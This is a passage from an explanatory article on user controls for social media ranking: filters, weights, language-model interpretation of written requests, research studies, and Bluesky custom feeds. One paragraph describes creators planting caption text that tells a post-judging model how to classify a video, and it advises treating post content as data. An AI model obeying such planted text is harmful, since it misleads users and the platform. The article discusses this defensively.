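
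Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Dieting posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Dieting posts let through, out of 10 | Innocent posts removed, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 3 | About 1 |
| Medium | 90% | 3% | 1 | About 6 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 0 or 1 | 19 |

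The best threshold depends on why the user made the request. Somebody recovering from an eating disorder might accept losing 19 cooking and fitness videos to avoid one about dieting, whereas somebody who is bored with the subject would not. A platform can't know the reason, but it can offer "less" and "none" as separate choices. "None" could use a filter with a low threshold, while "less" could use a weight, so that a wrongly labelled video is ranked lower rather than removed.

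The app could also keep a list of recently removed posts that users can check. Most people would never open it, but those who did could restore posts removed by mistake, such as a gardening video misclassified as dieting content. The platform would get corrections it can't get otherwise, because users can't report that a post was wrongly removed if they never saw it.

### Why the missed post may come first

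The dieting post that gets through is unlikely to be at the bottom of the feed, where it would do little harm. The filter has removed nine posts, but the models that predict engagement may still treat the user as someone who likes dieting videos. Meta says Facebook predicts how long a person will view a post partly from how many seconds they have spent on earlier posts, by topic.

A post that the classifier missed has no dieting label, so a signal based on labels might not raise its ranking. But the system also learns, without needing labels, which posts appeal to the same people. If people who watched the earlier dieting videos are watching this one too, the model may predict a 40% chance that this user will like it and a 10% chance that they will comment. In the invented feed's formula, that gives a score of 0.80, higher than the quarrel's. So although the control has worked nine times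 out of ten, a user who asked for no dieting opens the app and finds a dieting video in first place.

If the user then watches the video for a few seconds, the system has new evidence for recommending another. Deleting a tag under China's rules can fail for the same reason.

There are two sensible remedies. One is to leave past and future viewing of the removed topic out of the calculations, so that the model stops predicting that the user will enjoy it. This is hard to do perfectly, because the user's list of numbers mixes all their interests together, but the platform can recalculate the list without the dieting videos it has identified. The other is to check the top of the feed more carefully. A platform that can't run its best classifier on 1,500 candidates for every visit may be able to run it on the first 20 posts, which people are most likely to see.

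### Vague and overlapping topics

People disagree about what a topic includes. Suppose the gardening club's notice, post F, asks members to oppose a council plan to sell their allotments. It is a message from a club the user joined, but it is also about local politics, so a strict politics filter would remove it.

Examples explain a topic better than definitions do. Instagram users can tap a topic to see the types of videos that fit it, according to Social Media Today, while TikTok provides a written description of each topic. Examples are particularly useful for a label such as "day in the life", which describes a format more than a subject and can cover videos as different as a nurse's day and a millionaire's.

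Topics also overlap. Instagram's example topics include both sports and college football, so a user could ask for less sports and more college football. The obvious rule is to follow the narrower request, giving college football videos more weight and other sports videos less.

This rule doesn't help when neither topic contains the other. If a user asks for more cooking and less politics, a cooking video that makes fun of a minister matches both requests. Doubling and halving its score cancel out, which may be acceptable. But if the user has asked for no politics, the feed should leave the video out, because they will probably mind seeing politics more than missing one cooking video.

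### New slang and misleading labels

A list of blocked words goes out of date quickly because people keep inventing new ones. TikTok's Smart Keyword Filters address this by using AI to block related words too, and TikTok has said they also catch slang. ETCentric's *TikTok Adds Features Letting Users Fine-Tune ‘For You’ Feed* quotes a TechCrunch example in which blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation". It also quotes a suggestion that the filters could help against harmful trends such as "SkinnyTok".

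Lists of synonyms go out of date as people coin new words, so the platform has to look for new terms that appear alongside familiar ones, or in videos with similar pictures and speech, and then relabel older posts that use them. It also needs people to review the results, particularly for subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, where users may deliberately misspell words to avoid moderation.

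Widening the filter also hides some posts that users want to see. Someone who blocks "diet" could lose news about the Diet, Japan's parliament. TikTok shows users which words the system has added, and in June 2025 it promised that within months they would be able to deselect individual ones. This is a good feature because it lets people correct the system's guesses without understanding how it made them. TikTok also said it would double the limit on a user's own keywords to 200.

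Creators can also label their own videos. Instagram has tested letting them add topics to their Reels to reach people who share their interests, according to Social Media Today. Creators know what their videos are about, but they can gain viewers by adding a popular topic that doesn't fit or leaving out one that many people have blocked.

The two kinds of control should therefore treat creators' labels differently. If a creator labels a video "dieting", a filter can generally accept the label, because a false one mainly reduces the creator's own audience. When the same label would give the video extra weight, the classifier should confirm it first. Neither control should rely much on the absence of a label.

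### How long a choice should last

A request to see less of a topic can stop working even if it never expires. Suppose a user halves the scores of political posts, then spends a month replying angrily to the ones that remain. If the model responds by raising a political quarrel's score from 0.70 to 1.40, halving it gives 0.70 again, and the quarrel returns to the top of the feed. A fixed weight lets behaviour override the request, even though nobody decided that it should. A cap on the number of political posts would still limit how many the user sees, however high they score.

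Requests to remove a topic should normally last until the user cancels them. People often have lasting reasons for not wanting to see something, and a few seconds spent looking at it aren't a good reason to bring it back. If the user seems to have changed their mind, the platform can ask, but it shouldn't ask often.

Requests to add a topic are different, because the user's behaviour can reasonably guide recommendations later. Extra weight is most useful at the start, when the system knows nothing about the new interest. Facebook, whose version of Your Algorithm also accepts written requests, gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

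The extra weight could fade over time. In the rose-pruning example, the multiplier might start at 2 and lose half of its excess over 1 every two weeks, falling to 1.5 after two weeks and 1.25 after four. If the user watches a lot of gardening videos in those four weeks, the normal score of a similar video might rise from 0.23 to 0.40, giving a final score of 0.50, slightly above the initial 0.46. If the user ignores every gardening post and the normal score falls to 0.15, the final score drops to about 0.19. Before letting the topic disappear, the app should ask whether the user still wants it, since they may have disliked those particular videos rather than gardening itself.

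Other products use very different periods. Requests on Threads, Meta's text-based app, last three days, which lets people follow an event without changing their feed permanently, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. YouTube's inactive custom feeds expire after a few weeks. Either period can be sensible if the app tells users when the setting will end. But a three-day limit would frustrate someone who wanted to get rid of dieting videos.

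Users who don't know about the limit may expect a fresh start and not get one. An older TikTok feature let people "refresh" their feed, but the Mozilla Foundation reported that TikTok kept their data, showed new subjects for a while and then went back to the old ones.

### TikTok and Instagram compared

Instagram introduced Your Algorithm for Reels in the United States on 10 December 2025. It extended the control to Explore on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, according to its post *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated). TikTok first offered Manage Topics in the United States, then announced it more widely in June 2025 along with the smarter keyword filters.

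| | TikTok: Manage Topics | TikTok: keyword filters | Instagram: Your Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The same short list for everyone | Words the user types, plus related words | Generated from the user's activity; users can add topics |
| Control | A slider for each topic | Block a word | See more or less of a topic, or remove it from the list |
| Where it acts | For You feed only | For You feed | Recommendations in the main feed, Reels and Explore |
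| Stated effect | Changes how often a topic appears but doesn't eliminate it | Restricts videos that contain the words | Recommendations adapt to the user's choices |
| Stated duration | No end date; changes may take time to appear | No end date | No end date; users can update topics as their tastes change |

TikTok is clearer about the difference between a weight and a filter. It says that the sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely" and offers keyword filters for content people don't want to see at all. All the sliders start in the middle, as PhoneArena reports in *TikTok starts rolling out feature that lets you customize your For You*, so users can see that they can move each topic up or down. But the filters work on words, so a user can turn sports down or block the word "marathon" but can't block sports as a subject.

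Instagram's list is more specific, and one setting applies across the app, so users don't have to repeat their choices for each feed. Instagram also labels some recommended posts with the interest behind them, such as "From Running", and users can tap the label to change their preferences. These labels are probably the best feature of either product because they show users how a setting affects what they see. If a video about handbags is labelled "From Running", for example, the user can tell that it was matched to the wrong interest.

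The effect of removing a topic on Instagram is less clear. Deleting "running" from the list could mean that the system will never recommend running, or only that it will stop treating running as a favourite. In its announcement, Instagram says users can see "less" of a topic but doesn't promise a complete block. For another control on Explore, Meta says only that the system "will attempt to filter out similar content". This is honest about the limits of labelling, but users deciding whether to rely on topic removal to avoid a distressing subject need a plainer answer.

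When the tool launched, Meta called it "quite powerful" for steering recommendations towards specific interests, according to BetaNews' *Meta is giving all US Instagram users control over the Reels algorithm*. Only independent tests can establish whether that is true. Meta's description is also about adding interests, and a control that does this well could still be poor at removing them.

At least two million people had used TikTok's word filters by June 2025. Users had filtered more than 200 million words by then, and each person can filter at most 100. Two million is a small share of TikTok's users, though the true number could be several times larger or not much larger. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* is therefore too sweeping when it predicts that people "won't use it, of course", because they want an app to work out their interests without being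 told.

Where these controls appear probably also affects how much people use them. In June 2026, Mosseri showed prototypes that would open Your Algorithm when a user pulls down on the main feed or swipes up on a Reel, and buttons under each Reel to ask for more or fewer like it. He warned that some of these "might not work", according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

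### More from accounts the user follows

In the most popular comments on Mosseri's post about the prototypes, users asked instead for the algorithm to show them posts from people they follow. Your Algorithm can't do this, because it accepts topics such as "rescue dogs" but not sources. When a reporter typed "posts from people I follow", the app returned "no results found", according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

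Instagram's Following view shows users more of their friends only by removing every recommendation. Many people may want a mixed feed with a larger share of followed accounts, which the view doesn't offer.

Boosting posts from followed accounts would be one of the easiest controls to build. The system already has a list of the accounts each user follows, so it needs no classifier and makes no labelling errors. In the six-post example, doubling the scores of followed accounts gives A 0.80, B 0.90 and F 0.24, which changes the order from D, C, B, A, E, F to B, A, D, C, E, F. The news page and the friend's photo move to the top, and the recommended videos stay in the feed. Facebook offered a similar control in 2015, which let people choose which friends and Pages to see first.

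Mosseri attributes the shift to recommendations to personal posts moving to Stories and private messages. Mosseri argues that a feed in which "one in fifty friends posts a polished moment" isn't interesting, and that recommendations filled the gap. There may not be enough friends' posts to fill everybody's feed, which is a fair reason not to impose such a feed on everyone. It is a weaker reason to withhold the choice, because many followed accounts belong to creators and businesses that post often. Engadget notes that those creators regularly complain that their posts don't reach most of their followers.

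Mosseri says Instagram is working on letting users request people, moods and types of content. Requesting people could address the complaint if users can ask for all the accounts they follow at once, not just one named person at a time.

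## Letting users describe what they want in ordinary language

A slider for politics can't express a request such as "fewer political arguments, but keep local news". This request concerns tone as well as subject, since the user hasn't complained about calm political reporting, and it makes an exception for local news. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a useful control should help readers distinguish between the source, the subject and the style of coverage.

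A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can interpret a sentence like this, but the platform still has to connect the interpretation to the ranking. It can turn the request into rules that the user can read, convert it into topics or numbers that the existing system can use, or have the model evaluate every candidate post.

### One request, three methods

Two changes to the invented feed will show how these methods differ. Suppose post B is the local paper's report on a council vote, and a seventh candidate, J, is a post in which strangers from the same town insult each other about that vote. J scores 0.58, so the default order is D, J, C, B, A, E, F, with the two quarrels on top.

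*PILOT* describes a research system that builds feeds from rules the user can see. A language model turns the user's request into proposed filters or weights, each of which takes effect only if the user accepts it. An ordinary program then applies the accepted rules to a stored pool of up to 2,000 posts. The model labels posts by topic beforehand but never scores them, so the same rules and pool always produce the same feed.

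In the example, sensible rules would halve the score of posts about politics, except those from the local paper, and the order would become C, B, A, D, E, J, F. A poor rule might search for the words "political argument" and leave both quarrels where they were, because people rarely use those words while arguing. And if the model turned "keep local news" into a filter that shows only local news, the friend's photo would disappear too. But the user has a chance to spot these mistakes before accepting the rules.

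The second method converts the request into settings that the ranking system already has. With a topic list like Instagram's, the request probably becomes "less politics" and "more local news", because such a list has no setting for "keep". Posts B and J are about both subjects, so halving their scores for politics and doubling them for local news cancel out. J stays at 0.58 while D falls to 0.35, and the feed becomes J, C, B, A, D, E, F, with a political argument in first place although the user asked for fewer of them.

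The conversion failed because it dropped the word "arguments". Meta found in its research on Reels that matching people's interests depends on mood, production style, sound and motivation as well as topic. Any of the first four can matter in a written request, but a list of topics can't include them.

A platform can instead convert the request into an embedding and compare it with the embeddings of posts. Embeddings tend to capture what a text is about better than whether its writer wants more or less of it. The embedding of a request for fewer political arguments might therefore be close to those of posts full of political arguments. The platform should first separate what the user wants less of from what they want to keep, then use the first part to lower posts' scores and the second to protect posts.

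Searching with embeddings is fast enough for a large platform. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn adapted Meta's Llama 3 language model to produce embeddings. The system has a few milliseconds to fetch 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions, and it does this several thousand times a second. It uses members' topical interests rather than written requests, but the search would be much the same.

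In the third method, the model reads each candidate alongside the request and rates how well it fits. If it gives both quarrels 0.1 and everything else 1, multiplying the scores by the ratings gives the order C, B, A, E, F, D, J. Of the three rankings, only this one puts both quarrels last, which is a bit too strict for someone who asked for "fewer" arguments. Because the model rates posts one at a time, it can't account for how many arguments the user has already seen, so the system still needs a cap on arguments across the whole feed.

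Judging every candidate is expensive. If one judgement cost a thousandth of a US cent, judging 1,500 candidates on each of ten visits a day would cost about $55 per user per year, while judging only the first 20 posts would cost about 73 cents. The price per judgement is invented, but the first total would be 75 times the second at any price.

| | Visible rules | Topics or embeddings | Judging each candidate |
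|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Interpreting the request once and labelling each post once | Interpreting the request once and preparing each post once | A separate judgement for every user and post |
| Delay | A few seconds when the user writes the request | Milliseconds per visit | Seconds or minutes, unless the system judges only a few posts |
| Predictability | High, if the labels are right | Fair for topics, low for embeddings | Low: similar posts can get different ratings |
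| Correction | Edit or delete the rule | Change the topic; nobody can usefully edit an embedding by hand | Rewrite the request and look at the feed again |
| Result for the example | C, B, A, D, E, J, F | J, C, B, A, D, E, F | C, B, A, E, F, D, J |

A large platform would probably do best to combine them. It could label each post once for tone as well as topic, which takes the same amount of computation however many people use the label. It would then turn the user's request into a rule about "heated political posts", and use a model to check only the top of the feed for posts that the labels had missed.

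### Facebook's Your Algorithm

Facebook began accepting written requests on 13 October 2026. The feature covers both the main feed and Reels (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Users can edit the list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their activity, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt.

Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", and the user can answer in their own words. This addresses an old weakness of the buttons, which don't record the reason for a choice. Someone who rejects a cousin's post about a car can now explain whether they disliked the topic or didn't want to see posts from that cousin.

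According to Postoria's guide for brands, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), language models interpret what people write, and the ranking system uses the result alongside existing signals such as viewing and engagement. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. That speed is useful because people can see that the system has registered their request.

The control can also seem stronger than it is. Meta's engineers explained on 10 November, and Hutchinson reported the next day, that the extra weight for a newly added interest is temporary. The effect is therefore likely to be largest just after the user has tried the control. A temporary boost suits a request for "more gardening" better than one for "fewer political arguments", which the user would probably expect to last.

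Nobody outside Meta can work out how much weight a request carries relative to the user's behaviour. Postoria notes that the October announcement contained no formula for weighting these preferences and no schedule of countries. If a request is one signal among many, enough angry replies by the user could outweigh it, and the user cannot know how many that would take.

Trattner objects to this arrangement for firm instructions. Trattner thinks an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while softer "show less" requests can adapt to behaviour as long as the platform makes their meaning clear. This is a good division, but ordinary language doesn't always show which kind of request the user means. "I'm sick of political arguments" could be either, so the app would have to ask.

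### Dear Algo and Grok

Threads users can describe what they want in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". At the US launch, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, called the feature "as simple as posting what you want to see more or less of", as quoted in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. The feature grew out of a meme in which people complained to the algorithm this way, according to *How the “dear algo” meme forced Meta to change its feed forever* (Çıtak, 2026).

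Anyone who reposts a request adopts it for their own feed. People then don't have to find the right words themselves, and they can discover requests they wouldn't have thought of. But a reposted request can be hard to interpret. If someone in Leeds posts "fewer political arguments, but keep local news" and a friend in Cardiff reposts it, the system should presumably show the friend news from Cardiff. If it simply copies its interpretation of the original request, the friend will get news from Leeds.

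A Dear Algo request on Threads lasts three days, so a person who wanted it to apply all year would have to post it about 122 times. PPC Land notes that Meta's announcement didn't explain how requests interact with communities or custom feeds. A user who asks for less politics and then opens a political community could reasonably expect to see politics there.

X has promised something similar. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in October 2025 that people would be able to adjust their feeds, temporarily or permanently, by asking Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. It is unclear how far X has kept that promise. The scoring model in the code that X published in January 2026 has a design adapted from Grok's, but it predicts a user's reactions from their past behaviour and doesn't take written instructions. Anyone assessing X should therefore test whether a request to the chatbot changes the feed,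 since the use of Grok's technology in scoring isn't evidence that it does.

### What people do when they have every control

*PILOT* reports two small studies of people building feeds from real posts on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. In the first, seven people spent about an hour each choosing sources, writing filters for keywords and authors, and setting weights. They used filters when they were certain and weights when they wanted somewhat more or less of something. One person liked filters because their effect was "binary", and another avoided them for fear of missing posts.

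Participants often couldn't express what they meant with keywords. One wanted less political content but couldn't find words that captured it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors instead. The researchers then let users write requests and added rules that match posts by meaning.

The second study had ten participants, two of whom had been in the first. Each tried three sets of controls in a session of about 75 minutes. Each later set included all the controls in the previous one, and the ranking method stayed the same.

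| Set | Controls | Could predict the effect of a change | Trusted the system's interpretation | Found that the controls interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Preference buttons on each post | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Middle | Also keyword and author filters, written requests and a visible list of preferences | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Full | Also matching by meaning, weights, clickable topics inside posts, explanations and a history | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

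The system had to infer why people pressed the buttons, and it was wrong at least once for seven of the ten participants. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Clickable topics and keywords in each post let people point to the part they meant. When a post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, for example, a participant could ask for more of one and less of the other. But participants still had no direct way to act on a post's language or genre, or on whether they trusted its source.

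The middle set had a different weakness, which was that it mostly turned written requests into keywords. A participant who asked for academic papers got a rule for the word "academic", which few announcements of papers contain. The control appeared to interpret requests correctly but often didn't carry them out properly, which may be why fewer people trusted this set than the basic one.

Four people rated a simpler set of controls as more demanding than a richer one, mainly because mistakes were harder to fix with the simpler set. But some participants found numerical weights a burden. One called choosing a number "very random" and wanted the system to do it. Another participant, though, missed the weights when they were gone, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of a word.

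With the full set of controls available, nine of the ten participants still used the buttons and only four wrote a request. The others had already got what they wanted in other ways. Of those who valued language, three would start with a sentence to avoid inventing keywords, and three would write one only after keywords had failed. The most useful answer for a designer seems to be one participant's suggestion to use language for setting up a feed or making large changes, and the structured controls for particular things.

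Quick reactions also create work later. Each button press can add a rule that is too broad or soon goes out of date, and the rules can combine in ways nobody intended. *PILOT* calls this "preference debt". One participant expected to mess up the feed with the buttons and then visit the preference list every couple of days to repair it.

Bonsai turns a written goal into a plan for finding, filtering and ranking Bluesky posts. A study of 15 people who used it over several days had a similar result. Participants valued seeing how it built the feed, but *PILOT* notes that they also found Bonsai more demanding to use than a familiar feed. People who open an app to relax may not want to make that effort. In the *PILOT* study, one participant said they would close the tab and open Reddit if the feed started to feel like work.

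Studies this small can reveal problems but are poor at measuring how common they are. If seven of ten randomly chosen people have a problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The difference between six and nine people trusting a set could easily be chance. A fault that affects one user in ten has a 35% chance of affecting none of ten participants. The Pilot participants also weren't randomly chosen, since most worked or studied in science and technology, and everyone tried the basic set first. Nobody used the system long enough to show whether they would keep their preferences tidy, or whether their feeds would still suit them a month later.

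### Asking before building the feed

Better interpretation doesn't help if the user hasn't worked out what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tried to solve this with an interview. A language model asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it and what makes a post good or bad, and offers examples. After each answer, the user rates how important that preference is. For the request about political arguments, the model could usefully ask whether a quarrel over the council vote counts as an argument or as local news.

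All 400 participants in the study first described a feed unaided. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with instructions covering much the same points. Each person rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, and the researchers randomised the order so that nobody knew in advance which feed was which.

Of those who did the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the first. They also liked more of the posts in the new feed and disliked fewer. Those who got written instructions instead were almost evenly divided between their two feeds. This comparison is the best part of the study because both groups had a second attempt, so practice alone doesn't explain the interview's benefit. Being asked specific questions seems to help people more than being told what to think about.

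The sample is large enough to show that the interview helped on average. With about 200 people in that group, the margin of error on the 48% is roughly seven percentage points. But participants compared two feeds they had described themselves, so the study doesn't show whether they would prefer either to an engagement-driven feed. The result is also limited because they saw posts from a fixed collection, couldn't ask for particular people or images, and judged each feed once. Nearly three in ten liked their first attempt better, which is a good reason to make the interview optional and keep the original description.

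When Popowski and colleagues combined all of a user's preferences in one prompt, posts on topics the user had excluded could get high ratings because they met the other criteria. For example, an entertaining political argument might pass even though the user had excluded politics. They therefore used one prompt to remove unsuitable posts and another to rate the rest. Processing at least 10,000 posts took up to five minutes per feed. At about 33 posts a second, 1,500 candidates would take 45 seconds, which is far too long when someone opens an app. The researchers suggest training a smaller model to classify posts at scale.

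### How written requests fail

Users can catch a misread request more easily when it adds posts than when it hides them. If the system takes "keep local news" to mean "show more local news", the user will soon notice the extra stories, but if it hides too much, the user sees only a shorter feed. Pilot therefore requires a closer match to exclude a post than to include one. One Pilot participant emptied their feed by excluding a dietary keyword, then restored it by matching posts by meaning instead.

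Contradictions build up as people add requests. Someone might ask for fewer political arguments in March and for "everything about the election" in October. The newer request should probably win while the election lasts, with the older one returning afterwards, but the system can't tell this from the wording alone. A user with 12 stored requests has 66 pairs that could conflict, and one with 40 has 780. Few people will check these themselves, so the system should look for conflicts whenever a request is added and ask the user about any that would noticeably change the feed.

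Accepting a request and then silently failing to act on it is worse than openly refusing it. This can happen because no posts match the request, the models that predict engagement outweigh it, or the system never fetched anything suitable. A chatbot can make the failure harder to notice, because it can write a friendly confirmation whether or not the ranking has changed. The confirmation should come from the ranking system. "This lowers 14 of the last 100 posts you saw" is more useful than "Got it!", and after reading "This matches no recent posts", the user would know to try again.

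In the Pilot study, one person who discovered that a filter had no matches said that without this information "you just start piling on filters". Another pressed a button on the wrong post by mistake, saw the unwanted post return, and would have tolerated about two more before giving up. People judge a control by what they see in the feed, and without an explanation they can't tell their own mistake from a system error.

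When a model assesses each post, creators can also try to influence it. For example, a creator might write in a caption that the model should classify the video as calm local news. The system should treat everything in a post as material to assess, never as an instruction, and developers should regularly test whether such tricks work.

Requests can also reveal private details that clicks only suggest. Someone might write "no baby photos, I've just had a miscarriage" or "fewer pubs, I'm six months sober". The ranking system needs only the first part of each sentence, so the platform should turn that part into a rule, ask the user to confirm it, and then delete the explanation. It should not use the rule or the explanation for advertising. Dear Algo is a poor choice for requests like these because everyone can see the post.

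### An editable record of instructions

In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose keeping written requests in a log that users can change later. "Up" and "down" controls beside each request would let users strengthen or weaken it if the system had done too little or too much. The main aim is to help people see less of the content they habitually look at but would rather avoid. The proposal is a one-page outline, and the researchers acknowledge that a reliable ranking system of this kind could be hard to design.

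The up and down controls fit the Pilot findings well. The participant who missed the weights found it easier to press a button than to choose a word, and the one who disliked setting them didn't want to choose a number. With this design, the user writes a sentence once and then responds to what happens. Pressing "down" might change a multiplier from 0.5 to 0.35 without showing the user either number.

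A log of the user's own words would not be enough, however, because the words may look right even when the system has misread them. It should also show the interpretation and its effect. An invented example might look like this:

| Request | Interpretation | Effect last week |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer political arguments, but keep local news" | Lower the score of heated political posts, except those from the local paper | 41 posts lowered, 6 exempted |
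| "More gardening" | Add gardening posts until 1 March | 9 posts added |
| "Show me academic papers" | Raise posts containing the word "academic" | No matches |

The third row shows a mistake that the request alone would not show. A record like this also lets people remove old instructions and undo a change that went too far. This makes preference debt easier to clear, especially if the system marks rules that conflict or no longer match anything. But seven of the ten Pilot participants expected to open their preferences only every week or two, so the app may need to point out problems when they arise.

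But the record can't correct a wrong label on a post, and it can't supply good gardening videos if the system doesn't fetch any. It also doesn't help much with requests about the whole feed. Six Pilot participants wanted more variety, more balance or some unfamiliar posts, and one wanted the system to ignore their preferences for about a tenth of the feed. Rules about individual posts can't express these requests, although a platform could offer a separate setting that reserves some places for unfamiliar material.

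The record could also be inaccurate. A platform might show a clear list of instructions while its ranking system relies mainly on a hidden profile, so that deleting a line would not change the feed. *PILOT* proposes measuring "memory edit fidelity", or whether a change to the visible record reliably changes later rankings and explanations. In the example, a tester could delete only the exemption for the local paper and check whether the council report moves down. If it doesn't, the exemption wasn't affecting the ranking.

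## Letting users choose a ranking made by someone else

Every control described so far leaves the platform in charge of the ranking, so users have to trust it to act on their requests. Another approach is to let users pick someone else, such as a hobbyist, a charity or a newspaper, to choose and order the posts. The platform still stores and displays them. Researchers often call this middleware, because the outside service sits between the platform and the reader.

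Bluesky, which has more than 45 million accounts, has let users choose a ranking made by someone else since it introduced custom feeds in 2023. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that these feeds are the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendations.

### How a Bluesky custom feed works

Suppose someone runs a gardening feed and the user from the invented example opens it. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, part of the documentation for the open standard that Bluesky runs on, describes what happens:

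1. The gardening feed's server connects to a public stream of everything people publish on the network. It saves the posts that match its rules and ignores the rest.
2. When the user opens the feed, Bluesky looks up the server's address and sends it a request. The request carries a token signed with the user's key, so the server knows who is asking.
3. The server returns a list of post identifiers in order, such as G (pruning roses), H (growing beans) and F (the gardening club's notice).
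4. Bluesky fetches the text, pictures, author names and like counts for those posts and displays them.

The outside server controls fetching as well as scoring, so it can find G and H, which the default feed never found. It also needs very little storage. Bluesky's *Custom Feeds* suggests that most feeds can delete anything older than 48 hours. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, says that Bluesky places no constraints on the list the server returns. Users can pin the feeds they like to a bar at the top of the app and swipe between them.

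Most people who make feeds use a tool such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator instead of running a server, as did 21 of the 24 feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed. The feeds usually select posts using a list of keywords, which is often inaccurate. *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 1*, published on longform.social, describes a first attempt that selected posts containing "triathlon" or "swimbikerun". It let in a lot of irrelevant posts and still missed plenty of relevant ones.

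A few feeds are much more ambitious. For You, run by a hobbyist known as Spacecowboy, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else those people have liked recently. It can do this because likes on Bluesky are public. MySky shows its users the stages of its ranking and lets them adjust each one. By default it gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post seems, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*.

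### How many people use them

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds made by 41,955 people. By September the total had passed 100,000. About 44% of the feeds in the January data had no likes, and the rest had a median of three. Only 121 had more than 1,000.

Bluesky doesn't publish who has pinned or opened a feed, so likes are a rough measure of use, and they can be far too low for popular feeds. For You has about 53,800 likes, according to bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*, but Spacecowboy's *serving the for you feed* reports that around 72,000 people a day were opening it in April 2026. Roughly a million people like something on Bluesky each day, so For You was probably reaching about 7% of active users. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 users by the end of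 August.

Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* gives much larger totals: 6,500 feeds, 13 million users and 49 billion posts. It doesn't define a user, but the 13 million must include many people who opened a Graze feed once or twice, given how many are active on Bluesky in a day.

For You, a personalised feed built from likes, became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky in 2026, even though users had 100,000 alternatives. This is slightly awkward for anyone who hoped that people would use middleware to escape personalised ranking. But somebody outside the company made For You, and users can stop using it without leaving Bluesky.

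### Who pays

For You runs on a gaming PC in Spacecowboy's living room. It costs about $30 a month: $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server and $3 for domain names. That is about four cents a month for every hundred daily users. Renting a similar machine would still be cheap, at $245 a month.

These costs are low because Spacecowboy is unpaid, Bluesky stores and displays the posts, and the software only compares likes. Analysing the posts themselves is more expensive. MySky's full system costs thousands of dollars a month to run, so its developers let other feed makers use it.

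Companies that host feeds for other people have had more trouble. SkyFeed's developer said in March 2026 that the service was struggling, and in April Graze and its direct competitors, SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator, jointly appealed for support. On 26 August Flipboard, which makes a news-reading app, announced that it was buying Graze. Graze's whole team was two people, according to *Flipboard acquires Graze, the tool for building your own social algorithm* (Dina, 2026). Graze's founder wrote in the company's *Better, Together* (2026) that being such a small team had often slowed them down.

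Advertising earns feed creators a little money. Ads placed through Graze made up about 2% of the posts in one of the largest news feeds on Bluesky and earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year. The feed's creator gave roughly half of that to other developers. The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to earn more than their costs. Some disliked the idea of profiting from other people's artwork, while others thought it was fair for someone who maintains a feed to ask for a little money.

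### What the operator learns, and who moderates

The operator can see from each request who opened the feed and when. The operator also knows which posts it sent, and can choose to receive data from the app on likes, reposts, shares and other reactions. For You keeps a 200-gigabyte log that matches the posts it recommended with what people did next. Spacecowboy uses the log to improve the feed. In one test lasting more than a month, users pressed "show less" 5.2% fewer times with a new version.

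The data is useful, but it also gives a stranger a record of what the user reads. One tool developer told Zhou and colleagues that they would prefer nobody to collect it, and worried about personalised ads. Most feeds don't need the data; a keyword feed about gardening, for example, returns the same list to everybody. A platform copying this design could send the user's identity only to feeds that personalise, after asking the user.

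The feed's operator and Bluesky share moderation. The operator decides which posts to include and can block spammers or use labellers, which are independent services that tag posts, for example as AI-generated images. The app then applies its own checks. For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* links to a page where users can see which recommended posts their app filtered out or hid. The app's checks should come after the operator's so that an outside ranking can't bring back a post that the user or the platform has blocked.

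These checks don't catch a feed that changes its purpose. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that they could sell a feed to someone with an agenda and "no one would ever know". A platform could fix much of this by telling subscribers when a feed's owner or rules change. Publishing the exact rules would also help, but spammers could then see which keywords to use. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest showing examples of posts the feed includes and leaves out.

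### Reordering a feed in the browser

A browser extension can rearrange a platform's feed without the platform's permission. It reads the posts the platform has sent, scores them by the user's rules and displays them in a new order. An extension is therefore the only way to get an outside ranking on a platform that refuses to cooperate.

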